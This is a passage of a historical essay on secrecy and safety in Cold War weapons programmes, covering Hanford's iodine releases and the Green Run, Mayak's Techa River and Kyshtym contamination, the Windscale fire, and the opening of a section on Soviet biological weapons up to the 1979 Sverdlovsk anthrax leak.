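About 7% of the iodine is left after 30 days and about 0.04% after 90 days, so waiting the extra two months cuts the release by a factor of around 180. The longer wait delays the plant's plutonium by two months only once. After that, the plant can ship as much every month as before, provided it has room to store the waiting fuel.

In Hanford's first years, managers did not wait for the iodine-131 in the fuel to decay before dissolving the fuel in acid. *Iodine-131 Releases From the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947* (Heeb, 1993), which reconstructs the plant's operations from its logs, gives a cooling time of 30 days or longer. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* puts it at only a few days and attributes this to the urgency of recovering plutonium. Heeb's figure is better supported, but a good deal of iodine remained in the fuel under either estimate.

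The wind carried the iodine mostly to the northeast, where some of it settled on pasture. Cows ate the grass and passed the iodine into their milk. The thyroid gland collects iodine from the blood, so when a child drank the milk, the radioactivity became concentrated in that one small organ. According to the Technical Steering Panel of the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project, in *Radiation Dose Estimates from Hanford Radioactive Material Releases to the Air* (1994), drinking contaminated milk gave people 10 to 100 times as much radiation as breathing the iodine did.

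Doses were highest in western Franklin County, next to the site. The panel estimated that an infant there whose family kept a cow on fresh pasture received about 192 rad (1.9 gray) to the thyroid in 1945, with a plausible range of 45 to 824 rad. Natural background radiation gives the thyroid roughly 0.1 rad a year. Milk from a cow on stored feed gave about a fifth of the dose, because the iodine decayed while the feed was in storage. Hanford's scientists did not recognise the danger from milk until the 1950s, so nobody tested milk during the years of the largest releases.

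### How much iodine, and when

The dose reconstruction began in 1987, after the government had released thousands of pages of old plant records. Hanford's neighbours did not trust the Department of Energy, which owned the site, so the department let an independent panel direct the work and later handed the funding over to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The panel gave its figures in curies, an older unit equal to 37 billion decays a second. A petabecquerel is a million billion decays a second, or about 27,000 curies.

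| Year | Iodine-131 released to the air (curies) | Petabecquerels |
|---|---|---|
| 1944–45 | 557,000 | 20.6 |
| 1946 | 96,000 | 3.6 |
| 1947 | 32,000 | 1.2 |
| 1948 | under 4,000 (by subtraction from the total) | under 0.15 |
| 1949 | 8,700 | 0.3 |
| 1950 | 5,400 | 0.2 |
| 1951 | 27,000 | 1.0 |

Hanford released nearly 730,000 curies of iodine-131 in total. CD Summary, an Oregon public-health newsletter, puts the 1979 release from the Three Mile Island power station at 15 curies. The researchers' first estimate for Hanford's releases from 1944 to 1947 was 406,000 curies, which rose to 685,000 after they found plant records in a warehouse that nobody had known still existed.

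Heeb's monthly figures show that Hanford's iodine releases peaked after Japan surrendered, at about 89,000 curies in September 1945 and 92,000 in October. Half of the iodine released in 1945, and about 60% of the total released up to the end of 1947, went up the stacks from September 1945 onwards. Race pressure explains why the managers hurried in the spring of 1945, but it is a poor explanation for the October releases. More likely, the plant kept to its wartime schedule with all three reactors now running, and nobody outside the project knew enough to ask for a slowdown.

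The correction came from inside the programme. In 1947 the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the bomb plants from the Army and promptly reviewed their safety. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which investigated Cold War radiation releases for President Clinton in the 1990s, quotes the AEC's reviewers as saying that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949 operators commonly cooled fuel for 90 to 100 days. They also timed releases to the weather, and from 1948 they used scrubbers that removed an estimated 90% of the iodine from the exhaust. The chairman of an AEC working group argued that estimates of the risk were so uncertain that no limit above zero was satisfactory for the time being.

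Daily emissions fell to a thousandth of their wartime peak by 1949. Hanford made this cut without pressure from newspapers, courts or outside inspectors, which is evidence that a secret programme can correct itself. But releases rose again in 1951, while Hanford was adding reactors for the Cold War, and it took until the mid-1950s for better filters to nearly eliminate them.

### The Green Run

In the early hours of 3 December 1949, Hanford deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine. After the first Soviet bomb test that August, the US Air Force wanted to find plutonium plants such as Mayak and estimate their output from the gases they gave off. It had already practised by flying instruments near Hanford, but they detected nothing beyond two miles because the plant's emissions had fallen so much. In October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran the plant,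 agreed to raise emissions again for one night.

Workers dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the scrubbers off. This fuel held about 600 times as much iodine-131 as fuel cooled for 90 days. According to ACHRE, the plant released about 8,000 curies (0.3 petabecquerels) of iodine-131. *Green Run*, a later reanalysis based on the xenon released at the same time, raises the estimate to about 11,000 curies, give or take 3,000. The release was probably Hanford's largest in a single day.

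The plan called for weather that would keep the plume aloft and dilute it before it reached the ground. The weather was different, but Jack Healy, a Hanford radiation specialist, decided to go ahead. He later denied that the Air Force had pressed him. The plume hung over the area for several days until a storm moved it. Radioactivity on plants reached 400 times the level then thought safe for livestock to eat permanently, and some animals' thyroids contained about 80 times the permitted limit. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* reports that the contamination spread from Kettle Falls in northern Washington to Klamath Falls in southern Oregon.

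Healy's team could detect the gases more than 100 miles from the stack, but the experiment seems to have been of little use. ACHRE found no mention of it in the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence. A 1952 AEC report on detecting plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine surveys and mentioned the experiment only in a list of occasions when a certain instrument had been used.

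The Green Run released about as much iodine as Hanford's ordinary production released every three days in October 1945. The timing probably also reduced the harm, since few cows would have been grazing fresh pasture in December. Even so, the Green Run was the clearer breach, because in 1945 the operators were following their normal procedure, while in 1949 they switched off protections they had installed because they knew the iodine was dangerous. Herbert Parker, who was responsible for radiation safety at Hanford, called the risk "negligible" but wrote that his staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests". Healy later suggested that Parker would have objected strongly beforehand if he had known about the danger from milk.

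### The river and the tanks

Hanford's first eight reactors drew water from the Columbia, ran it through the core in a second or two, held it briefly in ponds and returned it to the river. Neutrons in the core made impurities in the water radioactive. Fuel rods also cracked nearly 2,000 times, but this added little to the radioactivity released. According to the Technical Steering Panel, the river received about 22 million curies (820 petabecquerels) of the five most important radioactive substances between 1944 and 1971.

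These 22 million curies were 30 times the iodine total, but they probably did much less harm. More than half was sodium-24, which has a half-life of 15 hours. People received most of their dose from eating fish that had absorbed zinc-65 and phosphorus-32. The panel estimated that someone who ate a lot of fish in Richland, just downstream, received about 1.5 rem (15 millisieverts) in total, nearly all of it between 1956 and 1965. That is roughly half the natural background dose in those years. Most other people received less than a few thousandths of a rem a year.

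These estimates left out the tribes who fished the Columbia because the tribes' diet surveys were still under way. The panel could give only a very wide range for salmon. Measurements of fish suggested that someone who ate 550 pounds of fresh salmon a year would receive less than 0.0035 rem. If the salmon had spent their whole lives in the river, which they do not, the dose in the worst year would be 0.63 rem.

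Hanford stored the liquid waste from plutonium separation in underground steel tanks, which still hold millions of gallons of it, as the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business reports in *DOE lacks clear cost, timeline estimates*. It built 149 of the tanks with a single steel wall, and the Department of Energy has long assumed that 67 of these have leaked about a million gallons in total. In 1973 one tank leaked 115,000 gallons over several weeks before the operators acted. Some of the waste has reached the groundwater, which flows towards the Columbia River.

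Managers cut iodine emissions a thousandfold within a few years, but they kept discharging reactor cooling water into the river until 1971 and putting liquid waste in single-walled tanks into the 1960s. They cut the iodine by letting fuel cool longer before processing it and by installing filters. Ending the river discharges would have meant replacing the reactors, since only the ninth, which started up in 1963, recirculated its cooling water. A programme that regulates itself may well fix the hazards that are cheap to fix and leave the expensive ones for later.

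### What the managers knew and whom they told

Hanford's health physicists knew from the start that iodine was the most urgent hazard. They studied the river's salmon in secret. During the war, DuPont, which then ran the plant, proposed a practice evacuation of the workers' camp, but Groves refused because he thought it would destroy the project's security.

In 1946 Hanford scientists wanted to know how much radioactive iodine local livestock had absorbed. Security agents introduced Karl Herde, a biologist at the site, to farmers as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture", who was testing an instrument for measuring the vigour of farm animals. While the agents distracted the owners, Herde held a radiation probe against the animals' thyroids. Years later he explained that news of a regional iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact", and that some of the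 other radioactive substances mattered to national defence.

The defence reason for secrecy was real. An enemy who knew how much radioactivity Hanford released could estimate how much plutonium it made, and the Defense Department also feared that descriptions of Hanford's filters would teach the Soviets how to hide their own plants. But officials could have kept the output secret and still warned people. ACHRE distinguished between hiding an activity's purpose, its methods and the danger it poses to people, and pointed out that needing to hide one does not justify hiding the others. It accepted that the purpose of the Green Run had to stay secret, but said it was not equipped to judge whether a warning would have revealed it.

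The same two motives came up again in 1954, when Parker warned that it might be necessary to close parts of the Columbia to fishing. Hanford gave the public no warning and no figures on contaminated fish until many years later. Secrecy loosened somewhat from 1957, when the contractors began issuing public annual reports estimating the dose to the most exposed resident.

The government kept the wartime releases and the Green Run classified until 1986, by which time the exposed children had reached middle age. Karen Dorn Steele, a journalist in Spokane, broke the story, and public concern led the Department of Energy to release the records that year. Full details of the Green Run emerged later, in stages, after more requests from the public and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

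### Did it make people ill?

Congress ordered the CDC to study whether Hanford's releases had caused thyroid disease. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, run by the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, began with 5,199 birth records from 1940 to 1946 in seven counties, some heavily exposed and others hardly at all. In the 1990s doctors examined 3,440 of these people without knowing their doses. Researchers estimated each person's dose from where they had lived and how much milk they had drunk, and the average was about 180 milligray (18 rad).

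The CDC's *HTDS Guide* reports that the risk of thyroid disease was about the same at every dose. The CDC concluded that if Hanford's iodine raised the risk, the increase was probably too small for the best available methods to detect.

The CDC asked the National Research Council to review the draft. In the resulting *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report*, the reviewers praised the design and fieldwork but thought the investigators had overstated the study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect). Their main objection concerned the dose estimates. Parents had to remember what a child drank 40 or 50 years earlier, and 38% of the participants had no parent or other informant available for an interview. Errors in the resulting doses put some heavily exposed people among the lightly exposed and vice versa, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were. The investigators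 had assumed a different type of error, which does not weaken the association between dose and disease.

The reviewers also pointed out that thyroid disease was more common in the counties with less fallout, possibly for reasons unrelated to Hanford, which could have masked an effect. The study also had few cancers to analyse. Under the investigators' assumptions, they would have expected 19 thyroid cancers without any radiation and 34 with it. They found 20, but could estimate doses for only 14 of those people. The count is much closer to 19, which is some evidence against a large effect, but 19 was a guess about how many cancers careful screening would find in an unexposed population.

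Scott Davis, who led the study, told HealthDay (*No Cancer Link to Nuclear Site Found*) that the study had enough statistical power to detect an effect of the size expected at these doses. More than 22 representatives of citizen groups signed a letter of protest to the CDC, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study*. ACHRE had predicted a reaction like this. Tom Bailie, a farmer who grew up near the plant, told the committee in 1994 that every family along a "death mile" had thyroid problems, cancer or handicapped children. The committee doubted that people like him would believe any federally funded study, however well conducted, after the government had hidden the releases for 40 years.

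Hanford's iodine may have caused some thyroid disease, but probably not an epidemic. That outcome does little to excuse the managers' decision. In 1945 they exposed infants to doses they could not estimate, through milk, a route they had not considered. As with the overlooked reaction at Castle Bravo, the danger they missed was larger than the one they were watching. The people exposed could have switched to powdered milk if anyone had told them.

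### Who ran Hanford and who checked it

The federal government owned Hanford, but private companies operated it. DuPont built the plant and ran it during the war for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, with a government promise to cover its liabilities. General Electric took over in 1946. The pressure to hurry came from the government, and the evidence points away from corporate cost-cutting as the cause of the contamination. In an interview on the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies* page, a former colleague of the senior DuPont engineer Crawford Greenewalt recalls that Greenewalt asked what extra environmental work would teach them but never refused it as too expensive.

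The AEC had to produce plutonium and to decide how safely to produce it, and no other body could overrule it. On 7 October 1949 it decided to publish a pamphlet about its handling of radioactive waste, with no specific numbers, to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria". On 25 October its representatives agreed to the Green Run. The AEC could take safety seriously, as it had when it ordered the cuts in iodine, but when another part of the government wanted an exception, nobody involved in the decision had the job of refusing.

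Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave civilian reactors a separate regulator. The weapons plants continued to regulate themselves and came under the Department of Energy in 1977. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that can investigate the plants and make recommendations that the Energy Secretary must answer publicly. The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant by itself.

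A criminal investigation did more to end the plants' immunity. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that shaped plutonium into bomb cores, on suspicion of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The raid was possible partly because a federal court had ruled in 1984 that hazardous-waste law applied to the weapons plants.

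By then Hanford's large iodine releases had been over for more than 30 years and its last river-cooled reactor had been shut for 18, so outside oversight deserves little credit for ending the releases or the reactor's operation. It did matter for the waste. In 1989 the Department of Energy signed a cleanup agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency and Washington State, which can take enforcement action when the department misses a deadline.

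### The bill

In 2016 the official low estimate for the cost of the remaining cleanup was $103.5 billion. By 2019 the range was $323.3 billion to $677 billion, according to the Weapons Complex Monitor's *DOE Dramatically Hikes Estimates for Hanford Cleanup Costs* (2019). GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in March 2026 that the estimates remain uncertain because officials at several sites have not yet chosen their final remedies. It also thinks filling Hanford's closed tanks with grout could save $18 billion.

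The Department of Energy's latest official estimate, from April 2025, is that the cleanup will cost another $364 billion to $589.4 billion and that active cleanup will end no earlier than 2086 (Exchange Monitor, *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*). The department has already spent $65 billion. Even the lower estimate is about ten times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in today's money.

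## What did secrecy do to the people around Mayak?

Mayak was the Soviet counterpart of Hanford. Builders started work in the southern Urals in 1946, and the first reactor ran in June 1948. Mayak's workers lived in a secret city, which dates to 1945 according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* (Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2015). The government left the city off maps and used the postal name Chelyabinsk-40. It is now called Ozyorsk and is still closed to outsiders.

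The people outside the fence were mostly Russian, Tartar and Bashkir farmers. Mayak contaminated their land and water in three main episodes.

| Release | When | Radioactivity that left the site | People living in the affected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid waste in the Techa River | 1949–56 | Over 100 petabecquerels (2.7 million curies) | 23,500 in 41 villages (1950) |
| Explosion of a waste tank | 29 September 1957 | 74 petabecquerels (2 million curies) | 270,000 in 217 settlements |
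| Dust from Lake Karachay | April–May 1967 | 0.02 to 0.2 petabecquerels (600 to 5,400 curies) | 41,500 in 63 settlements |

### The Techa River

Hanford kept most of its worst liquid waste in tanks, but in its first years Mayak poured much of its own into a small river. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) reports that 98% of the discharge took place between December 1949 and November 1951.

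The Columbia received about eight times as much radioactivity from Hanford as the Techa did from Mayak, but the Columbia is an enormous river and more than half of that radioactivity decayed within days. The Techa received 12 petabecquerels of strontium-90 and 13 of caesium-137, both with half-lives of about 30 years. The body treats strontium like calcium and stores it in bone, where it irradiates the marrow for years. Villagers drank the Techa's water, gave it to their cows and ate the river's fish.

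In August 1951, officials banned the use of river water in Metlino, the village nearest Mayak, seven kilometres downstream, but the other riverside villages got wells only in 1953 and 1954 (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, 2023). By about then, people had taken in roughly 95% of the strontium they would ever get from the river.

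Between 1953 and 1961 the authorities moved about 7,500 people out of 20 settlements. Average doses in those settlements ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts, the highest equal to about 700 years of natural background radiation. The authorities did not move Muslyumovo, 78 kilometres from the discharge point, and in 2004 its river water still contained six times the level of strontium-90 at which Russian rules call for action.

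It is hard to say how much of this an honest warning would have prevented. By August 1951, when the managers understood how bad the contamination was, most of the waste was already in the river. They could not have given a useful warning earlier, but people in the villages below Metlino drank from the river for another two or three years.

### The explosion of tank 14

Mayak later stored its most radioactive liquid in steel tanks set in concrete, each holding 70 to 80 tonnes. The waste gave off heat as it decayed, so cooling water had to run around the tanks constantly. In September 1957 the temperature control on tank 14 failed and the tank got too little water. The liquid boiled away and left a crust of nitrate and acetate salts.

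Nitrate supplies oxygen and acetate burns, so the dry mixture was in effect an explosive. It exploded on the afternoon of 29 September, at 330 to 350°C. The blast was chemical, with no nuclear chain reaction. The tank's temperature and liquid-level instruments should have revealed the fault days earlier, but they were not working properly, radiation made repairs difficult, and the plant had no backup safeguard.

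The tank held about 740 petabecquerels (20 million curies) of radioactivity. Around 90% of it fell within five kilometres, and the wind carried the other 10% north-east in a strip about 300 kilometres long, called the East Urals Radioactive Trace. The disaster is usually named after Kyshtym, a nearby town that did appear on maps. The figure of 270,000 affected people includes everyone living on the 23,000 square kilometres where strontium was at least twice the level left by worldwide weapons fallout, but officials treated only about 1,000 square kilometres as dangerous to live in.

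Two thirds of the fallout was cerium-144 and its decay product, which lose half their radioactivity in about nine months. Speed therefore mattered more than anything else, and most of the evacuations were slow:

- Three villages next to the site, with 1,100 people, left within 7 to 14 days.
- Seven more, with 2,280 people, left after about 250 days.
- Twelve others, with about 8,300 people, left between 330 and 670 days after the explosion.

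Russian radiation researchers later concluded that the last group had already received nearly its whole dose, and that moving them did little except lower their standard of living. The delay came partly from a shortage of housing and partly from ignorance, since the only laboratory in two provinces that could measure radioactivity in food belonged to Mayak. Officials set the first limits for contaminated food in May 1958, seven months after the explosion. Over two years, inspectors removed only 2 to 3% of the food and fodder.

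The first evacuees' doses are uncertain by a factor of about two. Standring and colleagues give an average bone marrow dose of 570 millisieverts, while *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* cites external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligray.

A widely repeated claim is that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness. Doctors who examined the evacuees found lowered blood counts, which recovered within three to five years, and no acute radiation sickness. Some of those doctors worked for Mayak's own hospital, which is a reason to doubt their findings. But acute radiation sickness generally starts at around 1,000 milligray, and deaths occur at higher doses, so hundreds of deaths among villagers would be surprising even on the higher dose estimates. Hidden deaths are more plausible among the soldiers and others who cleaned up the site, because they worked much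 closer to the tank.

### Lake Karachay

When the managers stopped putting their most radioactive waste in the Techa, they put much of it in Karachay, a small lake on the site. The lake shrank, and in the spring of 1967 the wind blew dried mud from its bed as far as 75 kilometres. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 22 terabecquerels (Standring and colleagues) to 200 terabecquerels (the study of teeth), both far smaller than the other releases. The 4,800 people closest to the lake received about 13 millisieverts each, or roughly five years of background radiation.

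Lake Karachay was in one sense a better dump than a river that people drank from, because it had no outflow. But the managers had mostly moved the hazard. Waste from the lake seeped into the groundwater and formed a plume of about ten square kilometres. Workers filled in the shallows between 1967 and 1971.

### What the villagers heard

After the explosion, the authorities made people in the nearest villages change their clothes, destroyed their houses, and killed and buried their livestock. They did not explain why. A Chelyabinsk newspaper attributed a strange glow in the sky to the northern lights. People along the Techa saw fences and warnings to keep away from the river but did not learn what was in it. Local doctors could not record radiation as the cause of a patient's illness.

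The exclusion zone provides the clearest evidence that secrecy caused physical harm. In early 1958 police began guarding 700 square kilometres of the most contaminated land, but local people went on using parts of it because they were short of clean pasture and hay, and nobody had officially told them that the land was radioactive. The police could not watch so much forest and meadow, so the plan depended on farmers choosing to stay away without being officially told why.

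The state studied these people despite the secrecy. Doctors examined thousands of them, measured the strontium in their bodies and collected bone samples from the dead. A Chelyabinsk clinic drew its first general conclusions about the accident in 1975, but the public could not read them until 1990. The programme was able to learn about the harm, but it kept what it learned from the people who could have used it to protect themselves.

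### How many cancers?

Since the 1990s, Russian and American scientists have used the Soviet records to estimate how many people the radiation killed. The main group now combines the Techa and East Urals populations, 47,950 people in all, of whom 3,783 had died of solid cancers (those other than leukaemias and similar diseases). Preston (2024), in *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts*, gives an excess relative risk of 0.06 per 100 milligray. This means that someone who received 100 milligray was about 6% more likely to die of such a cancer than a similar person who received none. If β is that risk per unit of dose and D the average dose, the share of the deaths that radiation caused is roughly

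$$\frac{\beta D}{1 + \beta D}$$

The average dose was 37 milligray, so βD is about 0.022 and radiation's share is about 2%, or some 80 of the 3,783 deaths. Separate studies of the two populations agree fairly well with this. *Radiogenic Risk of Malignant Neoplasms for Techa Riverside Residents* (Akleyev, Krestinina et al., 2008) attributed 2.5% of cancer deaths along the river to radiation. In the East Urals group of 21,427 people, radiation caused an estimated 26 of 1,039 deaths over 50 years. The East Urals estimate is less secure, because the excess was no longer statistically significant when Krestinina and Akleyev left out people who had also lived on the Techa.

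Radiation accounted for a larger share of leukaemia deaths than of other cancer deaths, because strontium collects in bone, next to the marrow. Akleyev and colleagues attributed 31 of 49 leukaemia deaths along the Techa to the contamination, excluding a type of leukaemia that radiation is not thought to cause. Researchers have since revised the marrow doses, and the estimated risk per unit of dose has fallen to about a third of its 2005 value. Based on the figures for the combined group in Krestinina's *Stochastic Effects of Environmental Radiation Exposure in Population Living Near the Mayak* (2024), radiation would account for somewhat more than a third of 86 leukaemia deaths.

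So the likely toll among the villagers is around a hundred cancer deaths, perhaps more, though this estimate could be off by a good deal. It leaves out children born after the releases, and a third of the combined group moved away or could not be traced. The doses are also rough, and Shishkina and colleagues put the typical uncertainty of a person's marrow dose at a factor of about three either way. The estimated risk of solid cancer has nearly halved since 2005, as the researchers followed people for longer and revised the doses upwards.

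The Hanford thyroid study found no effect distinguishable from chance. Researchers did find an effect among people along the Techa, whose exposure was slow and mostly low. Krestinina reports that their risk per unit of dose was close to that of Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, although many specialists had expected the same dose to do less damage when spread over years.

*Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* (Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues, 2015) covers 25,757 plant workers who started there between 1948 and 1982. Many inhaled plutonium, and the early workers received doses that later regulators would not have allowed. The government hid the dangers from farmers, but it also exposed its own privileged employees to them, so indifference to outsiders can't fully explain the harm.

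Outsiders could not begin to check any of this until the 1990s. The US Department of Energy paid for much of the work from 1994, and a group of Russian and American scientists reviewed it. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that the department ended its support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, leaving the scientists to finish and publish what they had.

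### Medvedev and the CIA

In November 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist exiled in London, mentioned the explosion in an article for *New Scientist*. He assumed that Western experts already knew about it. Sir John Hill, who chaired Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "rubbish". Lev Tumerman, a physicist who had emigrated to Israel, then recalled driving through the area in 1960, where road signs told drivers not to stop for many kilometres and to keep their windows shut.

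Medvedev looked for proof in Soviet scientific journals. Ecologists had published many papers on how strontium-90 moved through lakes, soil, fish and birds, without saying where the contamination came from. He worked out from the species that the place was the Urals, and from the dates and quantities that a single large release had happened in 1957 or 1958. He could do this because Soviet censors had let the science through with only the location removed.

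American weapons scientists were not persuaded by Medvedev's account. According to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), the preferred explanation in a Los Alamos report was a series of smaller incidents, sloppy practices and rumour. A team at Oak Ridge, however, took the accident seriously. Soviet records later showed that Medvedev was much closer to the truth than his critics, although there is still no good evidence for his claim that hundreds of people died.

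The CIA could have broadly settled the argument. It had collected reports of a nuclear accident in the Urals since the late 1950s, and released some of them in 1977 only after an American campaign group requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Opponents of nuclear power suspected the agency of protecting the American nuclear industry from bad publicity. That is possible, but the CIA also had an ordinary reason to stay silent, because publishing the reports would have revealed what its informants and spy planes could see.

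Secrecy also deprived other nuclear sites of a valuable warning. For more than thirty years, the Soviet Union hid the Mayak explosion, and what the United States knew about it stayed in intelligence files. Like Mayak, Hanford stored hot nitrate waste in tanks. In 1990, the year after Moscow confirmed the explosion, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to identify the Hanford tanks that might overheat or burst.

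### Windscale

On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, workers at Windscale in north-west England found a fire in one of the two reactors making plutonium for British bombs. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) describes the two accidents as the first major nuclear accidents to spread radioactivity widely. They are the closest this history offers to a controlled comparison. Both happened in rushed state weapons programmes that judged their own safety, but Britain had a free press and elections. Britons knew that Windscale existed and roughly what it was for, but little about its hazards.

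The causes were similar. Graphite in a reactor stores energy when neutrons knock its atoms out of place, and the operators had to heat it now and then to release the energy safely. Their temperature sensors were in the wrong places for this, so they applied a second burst of heat without knowing that part of the core was already too hot. The government had also been pressing Windscale for tritium, which it needed for a hydrogen bomb, and engineers had thinned the metal around the material in the reactor to produce more of it.

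The outcome was much milder, partly because Sir John Cockcroft, the physicist who ran Britain's atomic research establishment, had insisted on filters for the chimneys. The chimneys were already going up, so builders had to put the filters at the top, at great expense, and staff called them "Cockcroft's Folly". The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, though a good deal of iodine gas got through. The original estimate of the iodine release was about 20,000 curies (740 terabecquerels), less than a quarter of what Hanford's stacks released in September 1945.

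Within days of the Windscale fire, British officials had banned the sale of milk from an area that grew to about 200 square miles (500 square kilometres). They poured the milk away and paid the farmers for it. No safe limit for radioactive iodine in milk existed, so scientists worked one out over a weekend. At Mayak, setting a limit took seven months. The ban could work only because officials announced it, and the announcement allowed reporters and farmers to ask what had happened. The ban probably spared children the kind of dose that milk had given those near Hanford. A British government estimate in 1988 put the eventual deaths from the fire at around 100, but later studies have not found the rise in cancers that it implies.

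After the Windscale fire in October 1957, the British government was open about the contaminated milk but not about the full causes of the fire. Sir William Penney, the head of the British bomb project, led an inquiry that reported before the end of the month. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, refused to publish the report. He was trying to persuade Congress to share nuclear weapons secrets with Britain again, and he feared that Penney's account of poor instruments and muddled responsibilities would put the Americans off. His government published a shorter version that stressed errors of judgement by the staff, who had risked their lives to put the fire out. The full report came out in January 1988.

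The British government hid information that embarrassed it but shared what people needed to stay safe, while the Soviet government hid both. The British case supports ACHRE's distinction between hiding a programme's purpose and hiding its dangers, and it is evidence against blaming everything at Mayak on military secrecy. Dictatorship and poverty also mattered there. Democracy alone does not stop officials from hiding dangers, though. For four decades, American officials hid Hanford's iodine releases from its neighbours.

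### Were the plutonium cities alike?

The historian Kate Brown makes the strongest case that the two superpowers acted alike. Her book *Plutopia* (2013) compares Ozyorsk with Richland, the town where Hanford's staff lived. She argues that both governments gave plutonium workers good wages, housing and schools in towns that ordinary people could not freely move to. In return, residents accepted surveillance and asked little about their own health. The dirtiest work tended to go to people who lived elsewhere, such as construction crews, soldiers and prisoners. Brown thinks the residents' comfort kept them quiet at least as well as the security police did.

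Thousands of people at each plant knew something was wrong and very few said so, which fits Brown's explanation but not secrecy alone. The dates of disclosure also support her. Officials opened Hanford's early records in 1986 and Moscow admitted the Mayak explosion in 1989, so a free country disclosed only three years before a closed one.

Critics object mainly to Brown's treatment of illness and scale. She gives a lot of weight to what residents told her about their sick families, but one can't tell from such testimony whether the cause was radiation, poverty, drink, smoking or bad luck. Her reply, that the official studies rest on records kept by the institutions that caused the harm, is fair. But distrusting the records does not make the anecdotes more accurate, and the cohort studies did find extra cancers along the Techa, which one would not expect from a cover-up.

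Brown also estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies over four decades. These totals combine sodium that decays overnight, waste buried in the desert and strontium in drinking water, so the two plants may have released similar amounts and still done very different amounts of damage. Hanford's managers never let whole villages drink from a stream carrying undiluted waste from their chemical works, and they never had to move 10,000 people from their homes. The two governments were much more alike in how they treated information, and the American record on that is harder to defend than its record on contamination.

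## What do the Soviet biological weapons accidents show?

The Soviet biological weapons programme was as secret as Mayak, and from the 1970s it also broke a treaty. By most counts its known accidents killed between 70 and 100 people, about as many as radiation probably killed among the villagers around Mayak. But some germs spread from person to person, so an escape can end after a few deaths or grow into an epidemic. The outcome depends partly on how quickly doctors learn what they are treating, and the people running a secret programme have reasons not to tell them.

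### Two organisations, one programme

The armed forces started the programme in about 1928. By 1960, the Ministry of Defence had three institutes working on it, in Kirov, in Sverdlovsk and at Zagorsk near Moscow (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). It tested weapons on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea. This was legal at the time, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned states from using biological weapons but not from making them.

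The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned making and storing biological weapons, on 10 April 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, write that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, ordered a large expansion of the Soviet programme shortly after it agreed to sign. Zilinskas later put the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1972. If the earlier date is right, Soviet leaders already intended to break the treaty when they signed it. President Nixon had publicly ended the American programme in November 1969, so the Soviet Union was expanding its programme after its main rival said it had ended its own.

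Scientists also wanted the expansion, because it would bring modern genetics into the country. Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories on Soviet biology, which left its genetics far behind the West's. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good party connections, and General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme for years, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses. In Zilinskas's phrase, Soviet biologists chose to "play the military card". In the mid-1970s, while Western biologists paused some genetic experiments until they could agree on safety rules, Soviet biologists were winning money by promising weapons.

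The expanded programme had two parts. Smirnov led a new directorate in the Ministry of Defence, known by a post office box number, which ran the military institutes and later the test island. In 1974 the government also set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Tucker and Zilinskas count about 40 Biopreparat sites. Estimates of its staff run from 30,000 to 40,000. Tucker and Zilinskas give 60,000 for the whole programme in the late 1980s, including staff under the health and agriculture ministries. These figures may not conflict, since they count different things, but they come from former employees and historians, not payroll records.

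The cover stories misled insiders as well as the public. The Sverdlovsk institute officially studied military hygiene. Even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know why the leadership had ordered the work or how the army planned to use its results, and they learned some of what they did know from military colleagues who talked in relaxed moments. The cover was also partly true. The programme's scientists developed real vaccines, often in the same institutes that worked on weapons, and vets gave one of them, against anthrax, to tens of millions of farm animals. Someone who wanted to believe the whole effort was defensive could find plenty of evidence.

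### The leak at Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, was a city of 1.2 million people, 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The military institute occupied Compound 19, in the city's southernmost district, where about 5,000 people also lived in blocks of flats. The institute's main job, according to Zilinskas, was to mass-produce germs for weapons.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from the compound and drifted over the streets to the south. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin, and that form is seldom fatal with treatment. Infection from breathing in the spores is much rarer and much more dangerous.

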